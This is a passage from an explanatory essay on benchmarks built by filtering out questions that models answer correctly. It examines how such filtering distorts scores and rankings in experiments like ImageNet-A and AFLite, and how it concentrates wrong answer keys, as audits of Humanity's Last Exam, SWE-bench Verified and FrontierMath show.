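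*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and reports even higher agreement on the wrong answer, 87% among the models that got a question wrong. These percentages can't be used directly in the selection formula, because they measure how often models choose the same wrong answer, not how often they fail the same question. They suggest, however, that the failures have common causes.

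The Colombian results also show that filtering with more models leaves fewer questions. The best model got 90.5% of the questions right, so filtering against it alone would keep 9.5% of them. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a filter that required all 15 to fail would keep only 1.6%. Some of the remaining questions could have wrong official answers, since good models will tend to be marked wrong on them.

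Different models fail some of the same questions, which helps explain why a filter can lower the scores of models that were not used in it. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that stronger filter models generally lowered the scores of all models, but that a model built on the same pretrained model as the filter usually fell several places in the ranking.

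The overlap can also be weak enough that much of the effect disappears for a later model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal questions filtered until Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 picked the right option only 20.4% of the time with the question hidden. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 51.5% under the same conditions.

### The skills that disappear

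The easy and hard questions in the invented pool could test different skills. Suppose the pool is for a reading test. Easy questions ask for a fact stated in the passage, medium ones require connecting two sentences, and hard ones require understanding double negatives. Keeping only the questions that the filter model failed four times leaves 922 about double negatives, 188 about connecting sentences and none about stated facts. If the builder still calls this a reading comprehension test, readers may think the filter model's 10% score means it understands a tenth of what it reads.

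In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to filtering for this reason. They argue that a benchmark should test the full range of skills its task requires, and that a clear improvement on it should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task. Filtering can remove every question about a necessary skill because the filter model answers them all correctly. The remaining questions then sample that model's difficulties rather than the ability the benchmark is named for.

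A builder could reply that if a team wants to know what the best models still can't do, it is wasteful to keep testing skills those models have mastered. Bowman and Dahl's own figures lend this some support, since detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

This justifies building a test of the remaining difficulties, but not presenting its score as a measure of the whole ability. It also assumes that any skill the filter model has mastered can be safely ignored in every other model. A new model from another developer may be bad at finding facts stated in a passage, and the filtered reading test would not reveal it.

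Bowman and Dahl think this gap could reward the wrong kind of research. A developer can rank higher on the leaderboard with a model that makes fewer errors than the filter model, or with one that merely makes different errors. The test no longer includes the questions that would reveal those different errors. A developer could even try to exploit this by avoiding the filter model's training data, so that the two models' mistakes overlap less.

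The argument about missing skills also applies to benchmarks that the selection formula doesn't cover, such as ARC-AGI-2. Its builders report no filtering against language models, but they did move away from puzzles with only one or a few overall rules.

A score of 8% on Humanity's Last Exam measures how well a model answers very hard academic questions, but it would be a mistake to read it as the share of academic knowledge that the model has.

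### Adversarial benchmark contamination

*Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) uses the term *adversarial benchmark contamination* for a bias that can arise when builders make a new benchmark from examples that earlier systems failed. Developers then train and test new systems on it, so both the systems and their scores depend on their predecessors' mistakes. This can happen without contamination in the usual sense, where test questions leak into a model's training data.

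Suppose an image classifier often mistakes huskies for wolves, so the dataset's builders add thousands of husky photographs to the next version and remove many ordinary pictures of cats. A classifier trained on the new version may become better at recognizing huskies and worse at recognizing cats. If the test set has the same new mix, the classifier's average score will combine the effects of the extra difficulty, the improvement on huskies and the decline on cats.

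Mehrbakhsh and colleagues created this situation with small neural networks and standard image datasets. In one experiment, they altered a dataset of handwritten digits by adding hard images and removing the easiest ones. A simple network trained on the ordinary data scored 84.7% on an ordinary test. The same kind of network trained on the altered data scored 75.5% on the ordinary test and 71.8% on a test with the altered mix.

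The altered training had therefore made the network worse at the original task, and much of the loss was on the easiest images. The altered test contained no such images, so it couldn't measure that part of the loss. Larger networks were much less affected. On the same digits, a convolutional network did about equally well on the ordinary test after either kind of training. The experiments show that the bias can occur, but not how large it is in today's language models.

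Mehrbakhsh and colleagues separate these effects by splitting a score by difficulty. Overall accuracy is the share of questions at each difficulty level multiplied by the accuracy at that level, summed over all levels. In the invented pool, this is 0.6 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 2%, or 72.2%. A filter changes the shares. If accuracy at each level stays the same, anyone who knows the original shares can use them with those accuracies to calculate the score on the pool.

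Reweighting works only if the kept questions at each difficulty level are typical of all the questions at that level. Selecting questions that one model failed can easily break that condition, because it favours questions that exploit that model's particular quirks. Asking people to write questions that fool the model can break it too. Every level must also have some questions left. The four-failure test has none of the easy questions that made up 60% of the invented pool, so reweighting its results could not recover the 72.2%.

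## What have experiments on filtered tests found?

The selection formula predicts that a filter will usually lower the filter model's own score the most, and will lower another model's score only to the extent that the two fail the same questions. Three groups of researchers gathered evidence on this between 2019 and 2021, two with photographs and one with language tasks. Their models were far smaller than today's, but small models take little compute to run, so two of the groups could compare many of them on filtered and ordinary tests.

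### Photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong

In the ImageNet task, a program sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as goldfinch or school bus. By 2019, some people were calling the best classifiers superhuman. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) argued that the classifiers' scores were too optimistic, because a classifier can get an image right by using a shortcut. Cows often stand in green pastures, for example, so a classifier can learn to label an image "cow" mainly because of the grass. To make a test without such easy images, the team built ImageNet-A from photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got wrong.

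They first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They left out classes that are easy to confuse, because we learn less about a classifier when it mistakes a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier than when it mistakes a Persian cat for a candle. They then downloaded photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had tagged with these class names. ImageNet's own test set was too small to use, because the filter would have left some classes with no photographs.

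Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten different crops of each photograph. The team removed a photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited each type of confusion, such as mixing up Persian cats and lynxes, to 15 photographs. Graduate students spent several months choosing clear photographs that showed only one of the classes. The finished test has 7,500 photographs.

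For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs. The filter removed 89% of them, leaving 8,925. The limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, and the students picked 80. ResNet-50's accuracy on the original photographs may have been below 89%, because the two versions had twenty chances between them and a near miss was enough for removal. But it evidently recognized a great many dragonflies, and the test contains only about one in a thousand of the photographs collected.

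Hendrycks and colleagues then trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch and tested it on ImageNet-A. It scored 2.17%, compared with 0.5% for guessing among 200 classes. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes, and the team estimated that its graduate students would get about 90% on ImageNet-A.

The filter model in the invented pool recovered to 10% even after a filter that required four failures. The recovery here was much smaller, probably because the filter was so strict. The filter kept a photograph only if both versions failed on every crop and gave the right answer a low probability. The new ResNet-50 was also trained separately, so the failures can't have been quirks of one training run.

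Classifiers that the team hadn't used in the filter also did badly. DenseNet-121 scored 2.16% and VGG-19 scored 2.11%. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that image classifiers have weaknesses in common, and some of their examples are convincing. Classifiers labelled a swimming alligator a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in different frames. They also associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

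But the fall from 90% to 2% doesn't measure how serious these weaknesses are. The photographs came from a different source and were also filtered, and the team reports no score for ResNet-50 on an unfiltered sample of its downloads. The dragonfly counts suggest that the filter caused most of the drop, at least for that class, because one or more versions got a crop right or came close on nearly nine in ten of the original photographs.

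### Attempts to improve ResNet-50

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to raise the ImageNet-A score without changing the network's basic design. They first tested data augmentation, which alters the training images so that a classifier learns not to depend on superficial details. Training on images with the textures of paintings raised the score from 2.17% to 2.30%. The best technique, CutMix, which pastes part of one image onto another, raised it to 7.3%.

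More training data helped somewhat. A ResNet-50 first trained on about 14 million images, roughly ten times the usual number, scored 11.41%. Training on ImageNet-A itself didn't help. After extra training on 80% of the photographs, the network still got less than 2% of the others right. If one simple pattern had explained the failures, the network could probably have learned it from those 6,000 examples.

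Hendrycks and colleagues take the small gains from data augmentation as evidence that these techniques don't make classifiers more robust to at least some changes in the images. That may be true, but the comparison was harsh. Every network in it was a ResNet-50, the design the filter had targeted. The researchers also say they kept only the hardest photographs and ignored those of intermediate difficulty, where a modest improvement would be most likely to show. A technique could have helped ResNet-50 with thousands of moderately difficult photographs while barely changing its score on ImageNet-A.

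Changing the design of the network made a larger difference. Res2Net-50, which replaces some of ResNet-50's building blocks, scored 14.59%, and a larger version, Res2Net-152, scored 22.4%. DeiT-base, a transformer trained on ordinary ImageNet with heavy data augmentation, scored 28.2%. These models were better classifiers, but they also differed from the filter model, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each advantage helped.

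### The bend at the filter model

A larger comparison the following year showed how the filter had changed the scale. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran 204 image classifiers on ImageNet and many other tests. For each of the other tests, they plotted every classifier as a dot, with its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the other test on the vertical axis.

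Four of the tests used new photographs or video frames that nobody had filtered against a classifier. One of them, ImageNetV2, was an attempt to recreate the original ImageNet test set with new photographs. On all four, the dots for ordinary classifiers lay close to a straight line once the team had stretched both axes so that a percentage point gained near 0% or 100% counted for more. ImageNet accuracy accounted for practically all the variation in these classifiers' accuracy on ImageNetV2, and for 83% on a set of YouTube frames, where the fit was loosest.

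When ImageNet-A scores are plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the line has a sharp bend, which Taori and colleagues call a "knee". Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to guessing on ImageNet-A, however much they differed from one another. Among classifiers more accurate than ResNet-50, ImageNet-A scores rose steeply with ImageNet accuracy.

The bend is visible even with only a few models. The table combines ImageNet accuracies from Taori and colleagues with ImageNet-A scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. The two teams may not have used identical copies of each model.

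| Model | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 1.77% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 1.15% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 1.87% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50 (filter model) | 76.1% | 2.17% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 4.72% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 6.05% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 79.3% | 10.2% |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, accuracy on ordinary photographs rose by almost 20 points, while the ImageNet-A score rose by only 0.4 points. When accuracy on ordinary photographs rose by another 3 points, the ImageNet-A score rose by 8. As in the invented example, the filtered score barely moved at first and then rose quickly.

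Taori and colleagues measured an even steeper rise when they compared the two tests on the same 200 classes. For classifiers more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional point on ordinary photographs came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Classifiers already scored above 90% on the ordinary photographs, so each additional point removed a larger share of the remaining errors.

The earlier calculation, which assumed that each model gets right everything its predecessors did, gives a slope of about this size. If the filter model gets 10% of the full set of photographs wrong, each point a later model gains on the full set adds ten points on the filtered test. The match with the measured slope is only rough support for the calculation, because the photographs in ImageNet-A didn't come from ordinary ImageNet and real classifiers miss some photographs that their predecessors got right.

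Taori and colleagues attribute most of the bend to the filter, mainly because the bend falls at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the model that the builders of ImageNet-A used for filtering. In addition, the four unfiltered tests show no such bend.

A graph of scores could also start flat and then turn upwards without any filter, if the photographs were so hard that weak classifiers stayed near the guessing rate until they became good enough to recognize some of them. But then it would be a coincidence that the turn comes at ResNet-50 rather than at AlexNet or a much stronger network.

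Researchers could test this directly by filtering the same downloads with AlexNet and checking whether the bend moves down to AlexNet's accuracy. Taori and colleagues don't report a control experiment like this, but they do raise the related question of whether later models would improve as quickly on a test made with ResNet-50 and a different filtering procedure, AFLite.

On the unfiltered tests, classifiers lost fewer points at first, but later classifiers were slow to win them back. On ImageNetV2, the expected loss was 8.6 points, and the best network still lost 7.5 even though it had trained on a private Google collection of 300 million images. New classifiers improved fastest on the filtered test, which had the worst first scores. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering doesn't necessarily make a test harder in the long run.

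### How AFLite filters a language test

Phang and colleagues came closer to running the missing control, using language tasks instead of photographs. They filtered existing tests separately with each of 18 models to check how the choice of filter model affected the results.

Two of the tests, SNLI and MNLI, cover natural language inference. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. None of the four had been filtered before. A second filter would have made the results hard to interpret.

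AFLite doesn't simply delete the questions that the filter model answers correctly. It deletes questions whose answers a much simpler program can work out from the filter model's internal representation of the text. Phang and colleagues applied it in these steps:

1. They trained the filter model on a small part of the training data (10% for SNLI and MNLI) and used it to turn each of the other examples into a list of numbers.
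2. They drew a random portion of the remaining training examples and fitted a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the numbers alone.
3. They ran this classifier on the test questions and on the training examples that it hadn't learned from, and repeated the last two steps with new random draws.
4. For each question, they calculated the share of these classifiers that got it right.
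5. They removed every test question whose share reached a set threshold, along with the most predictable training examples.
6. They repeated the process from step 2 with the examples that were left, until a round found too few predictable training examples to continue.

Suppose the threshold is 75% and the researchers have fitted 50 simple classifiers. They remove a question that 46 of the classifiers get right (92%), but keep one that only 20 get right (40%) for the next round.

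The original version of AFLite trains its simple classifiers partly on the examples being filtered. Phang and colleagues kept the test questions out of that training. They also set no limit on how many test questions a single round could remove, and in most cases the first round removed more than half of them. Stronger filter models tended to remove more questions in that round.

The team then trained fresh copies of all 18 models on each task and ran them on the full tests and every filtered version. They repeated the training and filtering with three random seeds each and averaged the results.

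### Scores and rankings after filtering

On the full MNLI test, 16 of the 18 models scored between 81% and 91%. Phang and colleagues then filtered the test with the strongest model, a large version of Microsoft's language model DeBERTa. No model scored above 45% on the filtered test, and guessing would give about 33%. People had also disagreed more often about the remaining questions, so some of the lost points may reflect unclear questions rather than weak models.

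The filter had less effect on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Most models still scored far above the guessing rate on them, even after filtering with the strongest model. Phang and colleagues suspect this is because the models didn't yet perform very well on these tests. Half of the models scored below 70% on the full Cosmos QA test, for example. When a filter model performs less well on a test, the simple classifiers built on it identify fewer easy questions, so more of them stay in the test. If this is right, a filter lowers scores most on tests that models had nearly saturated, which are also the tests that builders are most eager to replace.

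Filtering also changed the order of the models. On the full MNLI test, the strongest model was 30 points ahead of the weakest. On the versions of MNLI and SNLI made with strong filter models, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, and their order depended on which model did the filtering. Rankings changed less on the two common-sense tests, where stronger models still tended to score higher, though the exact order wasn't stable.

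Phang and colleagues suggest that the filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the shuffling may be what one should expect from any test on which models have to guess at many of the questions. If, for example, 400 questions survive and a model gets 40% of them right, its score has a standard error of about 2.4 points. With 18 models within a 10-point range, chance alone could swap many neighbours in the ranking. In either case, the ranking isn't a dependable way to choose between two models.

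### The penalty for the filter model and its relatives

Random noise should raise a model's rank about as often as it lowers it. To check for a systematic effect, the team compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the version filtered by the same pretrained model. No model's rank improved, and all but the weakest models, which had no room to fall, dropped several places.

The copy that did the filtering and the copy that took the test were trained on the task separately, but they shared the same pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general text. The penalty can therefore affect models that took no part in the filtering. A new model built on the same pretrained base as a filter model will probably incur some of it.

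This result also fills part of the gap left by Taori and colleagues. When Phang's team changed the filter model, the extra loss shifted to a different model. The selection formula predicts this shift, which is hard to explain if the filtered questions are just difficult for all models. The result doesn't fully replicate the ImageNet-A finding, because the team looked at changes in rank and not at whether a bend in the scores moved with the filter model.

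Filtering with a stronger model can make a test easier for some models, even if it makes the test harder for most. On three of the four tests, the weakest models did slightly better when the filter model was stronger. As one explanation, Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models depend on crude rules, such as assuming that a passage implies any statement that repeats its words. Filtering with a weak model keeps the questions on which those rules give the wrong answer, so weak models then score below the guessing rate. A stronger filter model answers many of these questions correctly, so AFLite removes them.

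Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with a varied group of models might spread the penalty more evenly, though it would take more computation. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam did something similar by checking questions against models from three companies. Any model related to one of the filter models may still lose some points. Phang and colleagues also advise researchers not to judge a filtered test's difficulty by the filter model's own score.

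### Questions that people wrote against a model

Phang and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same effects in tests made by adversarial collection. They trained models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI.

About half of the models did no better than guessing on round 1, which the writers had written to fool BERT-Large. On rounds 2 and 3, written to fool RoBERTa-Large, most models scored at the guessing rate, and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better. RoBERTa-Large itself scored markedly below the guessing rate, a sign that the writers had found statements that led this particular model to the wrong label.

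AdversarialQA, a test of reading comprehension, allows a cleaner comparison of target models than Adversarial NLI, where each new target had also trained on the questions from earlier rounds. AdversarialQA has three separate sets of questions, collected in the same way, with one aimed at an older system called BiDAF, one at BERT-Large and one at RoBERTa-Large.

Models generally scored lower on the AdversarialQA sets written to fool stronger models, including models that the writers hadn't targeted. Almost all of them still gave exactly the right answer to more than 10% of the questions. The targeted models' scores seemed to drop slightly more than the others', but stronger models still tended to score higher.

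This is weak evidence that a test penalizes the model it was written against. Phang's team could examine only two targets, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, and neither was among the strongest models in the study. Strong filter models distorted the rankings most in the AFLite experiments, so these two tests may understate the effect of writing questions against the best model available. Collecting several versions of a test, each with a different target, would settle the matter, but it is expensive because people have to write every question.

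### Larger language models

The 18 models in Phang's study had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Most were built to classify text rather than write it, and each had trained on thousands of examples of the task before the test. Current language models usually answer questions without such training, so the fall from about 90% to 45% can't be used to estimate how much a filter lowers their scores.

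AFLite is also hard to apply to a test like Humanity's Last Exam. It needs a large set of training examples of the same kind as the test questions, and the exam has only 2,500 public questions spread over more than a hundred subjects.

The results described above for newer models agree with the older experiments, but the gap between filter models and others varies. It was large on the legal questions filtered against Haiku 4.5 and only about 3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. A small gap at launch is weak evidence that the filter had little effect, and results on the ImageNet-A photographs suggest one reason why. DenseNet-121 was not used in the filtering but scored within a hundredth of a point of ResNet-50, and the filter's effect became visible only when researchers added stronger networks to the comparison.

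## How much of the remaining error lies in the questions?

The calculations so far assume that every official answer is right. But hard tests contain a fair number of questions whose official answer is wrong or whose wording doesn't determine a single answer. Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of these flawed questions, because a model that works out the right answer to one is marked wrong, and the question stays in the test.

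*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from Humanity's Last Exam about a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The official answer located the damage in the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem. The correct answer is the midbrain, which contains that nerve's nucleus. A model that answered "midbrain" during the exam's automatic check would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass.

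### How filtering concentrates wrong keys

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 questions, of which 30 (3%) have wrong answer keys. The filter model solves 80% of the 970 valid questions, so it fails 194 of them. It is also marked wrong on all 30 questions with wrong keys. The filter keeps these 224 questions, and 13% of them have wrong keys. With a stronger filter model that solves 95% of the valid questions, the share rises to 38%.

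| Filter model's accuracy on valid questions | Valid questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Wrong keys as a share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% |
| 80% | 194 | 30 | 13% |
| 95% | 49 | 30 | 38% |
| 99% | 10 | 30 | 76% |

If e is the share of wrong keys in the pool and a is the filter model's accuracy on the valid questions, then:

share of wrong keys in the test = e ÷ (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

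The question writers are equally careful in every row of the table, so the test gets worse only because a better filter model leaves fewer valid questions.

Requiring more failures also raises the share of questions with wrong keys. A model sometimes solves a valid question on its second or third try, but it will keep "failing" a question with a wrong key. If 3% of the questions in the earlier invented pool of 10,000 had wrong keys, spread evenly over the difficulty levels, they would make up 10% of the one-failure test and 22% of the four-failure test.

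This arithmetic assumes that a model almost never gives the same wrong answer as the key. That is reasonable for questions with short exact answers. If the correct answer is 9 and the key lists 7, a model is unlikely to answer 7. The assumption is less reasonable for multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick the same wrong option by chance, and for questions on which models tend to make the writer's mistake. A model may also have seen the official answer during training. If the filter model matched one wrong key in five, the shares would fall from 13% to 11% and from 38% to 33%.

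Human review after the filter lowers the share of wrong answer keys. If reviewers caught half of the wrong keys and rejected no valid questions, the share would fall from 38% to 24%. The number of errors in a published test therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly people checked the answers.

### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Because the exam's reviewers could skip any check that would take more than five minutes, they accepted many of the official answers mainly on the writers' word.

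Phan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe several attempts to make up for it. After the release, they invited the public to report errors and checked each report by hand, asking the question's writer where appropriate. They also recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full.

Before the release, the organizers ran two audits of 200 questions each, in which experts reviewed the answers and the question writers could reply to objections. In the first audit, they found types of question that often caused trouble, such as open-ended questions, questions that depended on rounded numbers, and questions by writers whose submissions they had often rejected. They removed or revised similar questions throughout the exam, then audited a new sample. From this process, they estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4%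 of the public questions. With a sample of 200, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 20%.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, found a higher error rate for chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked 321 text-only questions using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure for the contradicted answers and adds that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. Ríos thinks the high error rate stems from how the organizers selected questions,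 as the arithmetic above would suggest.

In response, Phan's team had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimated a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which the team considers close to FutureHouse's method. If so, more than half of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% comes from the difference in review rules.

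They give three reasons to prefer their own procedure:

- A lone reviewer can miss something decisive. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the official answer, and the others didn't.
- Some questions draw on the writer's own experiments, so an outsider may find nothing in the literature to support a correct answer.
- Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the options, and a reviewer who looks for a perfect answer will reject them unfairly.

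The first reason is persuasive, since a reviewer who never hears a reply will flag some questions they have misread. The second is weaker, because if only the writer can check an answer, the exam's reviewers couldn't confirm it either. This reason also explains a lack of published support better than it explains papers that contradict the answer, which FutureHouse reported for its 30%.

Letting writers reply to objections could also push the rate too low, because they have an interest in defending their questions. FutureHouse's method can also produce errors, because an AI agent can misread a paper and a published paper can be wrong. But even by the lower figure, experts still disputed nearly one answer in five after discussing it.

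### Disagreement is not the same as error

A question on which experts disagree may still have a correct official answer. One question in the exam concerns speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question asks what acceptance rate to expect when the same model does both jobs. The official answer was "less than 1", because the two jobs use different routines on the graphics card and produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues class this answer as an error and changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value, but an engineer who has seen rates just below 1 on real hardware might defend the original.

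Filtering collects disputed questions as well as questions with wrong answer keys. Phang and colleagues found that AFLite kept a disproportionate number of test questions on which the labellers had disagreed. Suppose three out of five labellers say that a passage implies a statement and two say it doesn't. The official label follows the majority. A model that sides with the other two gets the question wrong, so the filter is more likely to keep that question than one on which all five agreed.

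Phang and colleagues point out that low agreement among annotators doesn't mean the label is wrong, because people often differ for good reasons over hard questions about language. But they warn that comparisons between models then depend on the most disputed labels, and that simple accuracy can be misleading on such questions. If two models differ by 2 points on a filtered test, the higher-scoring one may just agree more often with the majority of annotators on questions where people reasonably differ.

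A disputed question also lowers a good model's score less than a wrong answer key does. If a model gives the official answer to disputed questions half of the time, it loses an average of half a point on each one. A model that always reasons correctly loses the whole point when the key is wrong.

### A corrected edition of the exam

Zhai and colleagues, from the Chinese company Alibaba and its language-model team, Qwen, checked all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its official answer and its explanation separately. Several models also tried each question eight times, and in-house experts weighed all the evidence. They accepted 668 questions without changes.

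In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the flawed questions, and models suggested more. The in-house experts then chose or combined these proposals, as long as each question still tested what its writer intended. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain, for example because experts couldn't agree or the team lacked the necessary specialist.

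Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but not all of the other 73% had wrong answers. The team accepted a question only with positive evidence that it was sound. Many of the revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and others repaired garbled formulas.

The changes in model scores give a better idea of how many flaws mattered. The table compares accuracy on the text-only questions in the original and corrected editions, averaged over five runs. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or official answer the team changed. Zhai and colleagues give slightly different gains for some models in the text of their paper.

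| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
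| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the text-only exam. The same calculation gives the same figure for four of the other models, 24% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking and 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2. So the team changed the wording or the official answer of roughly one question in four. That share is higher than the 15.4% on which experts disagreed in Phan's audit, partly because it includes repairs to notation that a reviewer might have overlooked or forgiven.

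Most of the models also scored higher on the corrected questions than on the rest of the exam. The same figures imply that GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the questions the team left unchanged, compared with 52.5% on the corrected ones. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the two scores are about 32% and 47.5%. Only Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same on both.

Filtering would produce this pattern. Valid questions got into the exam only if they were hard, but easy questions could also get in if their keys were wrong. Models would do well on those easy questions once somebody corrected the keys.

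Two other explanations are possible. The questions that the team left alone include the 689 uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong keys. Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers as secondary evidence when repairing questions. People made the final decisions, but answers chosen partly on this evidence will tend to agree with the models' answers. The corrected edition may therefore overstate how much the old keys had lowered the models' scores. Experts who hadn't seen any model's answers could measure this bias by solving a sample of the revised questions.

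The seven models finish in the same order on both editions, apart from a tie that the corrections broke, although some of the gaps narrowed. Anyone using the original exam only to choose the best of these models would therefore have chosen the same one. But if the new answer keys are right, GPT-5.2's original score of 33% understated the share of expert questions it could answer by about 10 points.

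Wrong answer keys also make a model look overconfident, because some of its confident correct answers are marked wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% on the changed questions and from 45% to 36% across the whole exam. Wrong keys may also explain part of the overconfidence that Phan's team reported in earlier models.

Phan and colleagues have announced their own edition, HLE-Rolling, which they plan to update regularly with corrections and new questions. They intend researchers to move to it when the best models approach the highest score the original exam allows.

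### Audits of coding and mathematics tests

Hard tests that nobody filtered against models also contain errors. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software. A model reads a description of the bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI released it in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three engineers on each problem, and removed those with faulty tests or descriptions. They did not use models' success on a problem as a reason to remove it.

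OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. Together they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, despite the earlier review.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests accepted only repairs that included a function called "get_annotation", a name that a programmer could only have guessed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for fixes beyond those described. One description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

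The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, all of which o3 had trouble with. About 82 of them were flawed, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. If the other 362 problems are sound, selecting the ones o3 had trouble with raised the share of flawed problems from 16% to 59%. A new, harder benchmark made from those 138 problems would have consisted mostly of flawed ones.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. This is a share of the whole benchmark, so it is comparable with the 16%, not the 59.4%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the flaws to the use of tasks from real software projects, because such tasks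 can be too strict, too vague or misleading when a model has to solve them from a description.

FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, needed corrections on a similar scale. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected edition that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. This figure also covers all the problems, not only those that models had failed. Some wording errors don't change a problem's answer, so the share of problems with wrong answer keys may have been lower.

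These audits suggest that the filter doesn't account for all the errors in Humanity's Last Exam. Checking a very hard question can take as long as solving it, and few people are qualified to do either, so some wrong answers will remain however the builders choose their questions. The organizers could audit the drafts that the filter rejected to estimate how much it raised the error rate. If nearly all of those drafts had correct answer keys, while 15% of the published questions had disputed ones, the filter and the selection that followed it would account for most of the concentration of errors in the published set.

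### The ceiling on scores

If some of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score below 100%. If the official answers to all of the disputed 15.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong, that model would score about 85%. If those questions were instead open to real dispute, and the model agreed with the official answer half of the time, it would score about 92%.

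The next table shows how steadily improving models would fare on a test where 15% of the answer keys are wrong, assuming no model ever matches a wrong key.

| Valid questions solved | Score on the test | Share of the apparent mistakes that come from wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 34% | 23% |
| 80% | 68% | 47% |
| 95% | 81% | 78% |
| 100% | 85% | 100% |

Wrong answer keys matter little while models score low. A model that scores 34% would have scored 40% if every key were correct, and most of its mistakes are real. By the time a model scores 81%, wrong keys account for nearly four out of five of its apparent mistakes. Keeping only the questions that model is marked wrong on would produce a new test in which 78% of the questions have wrong keys.

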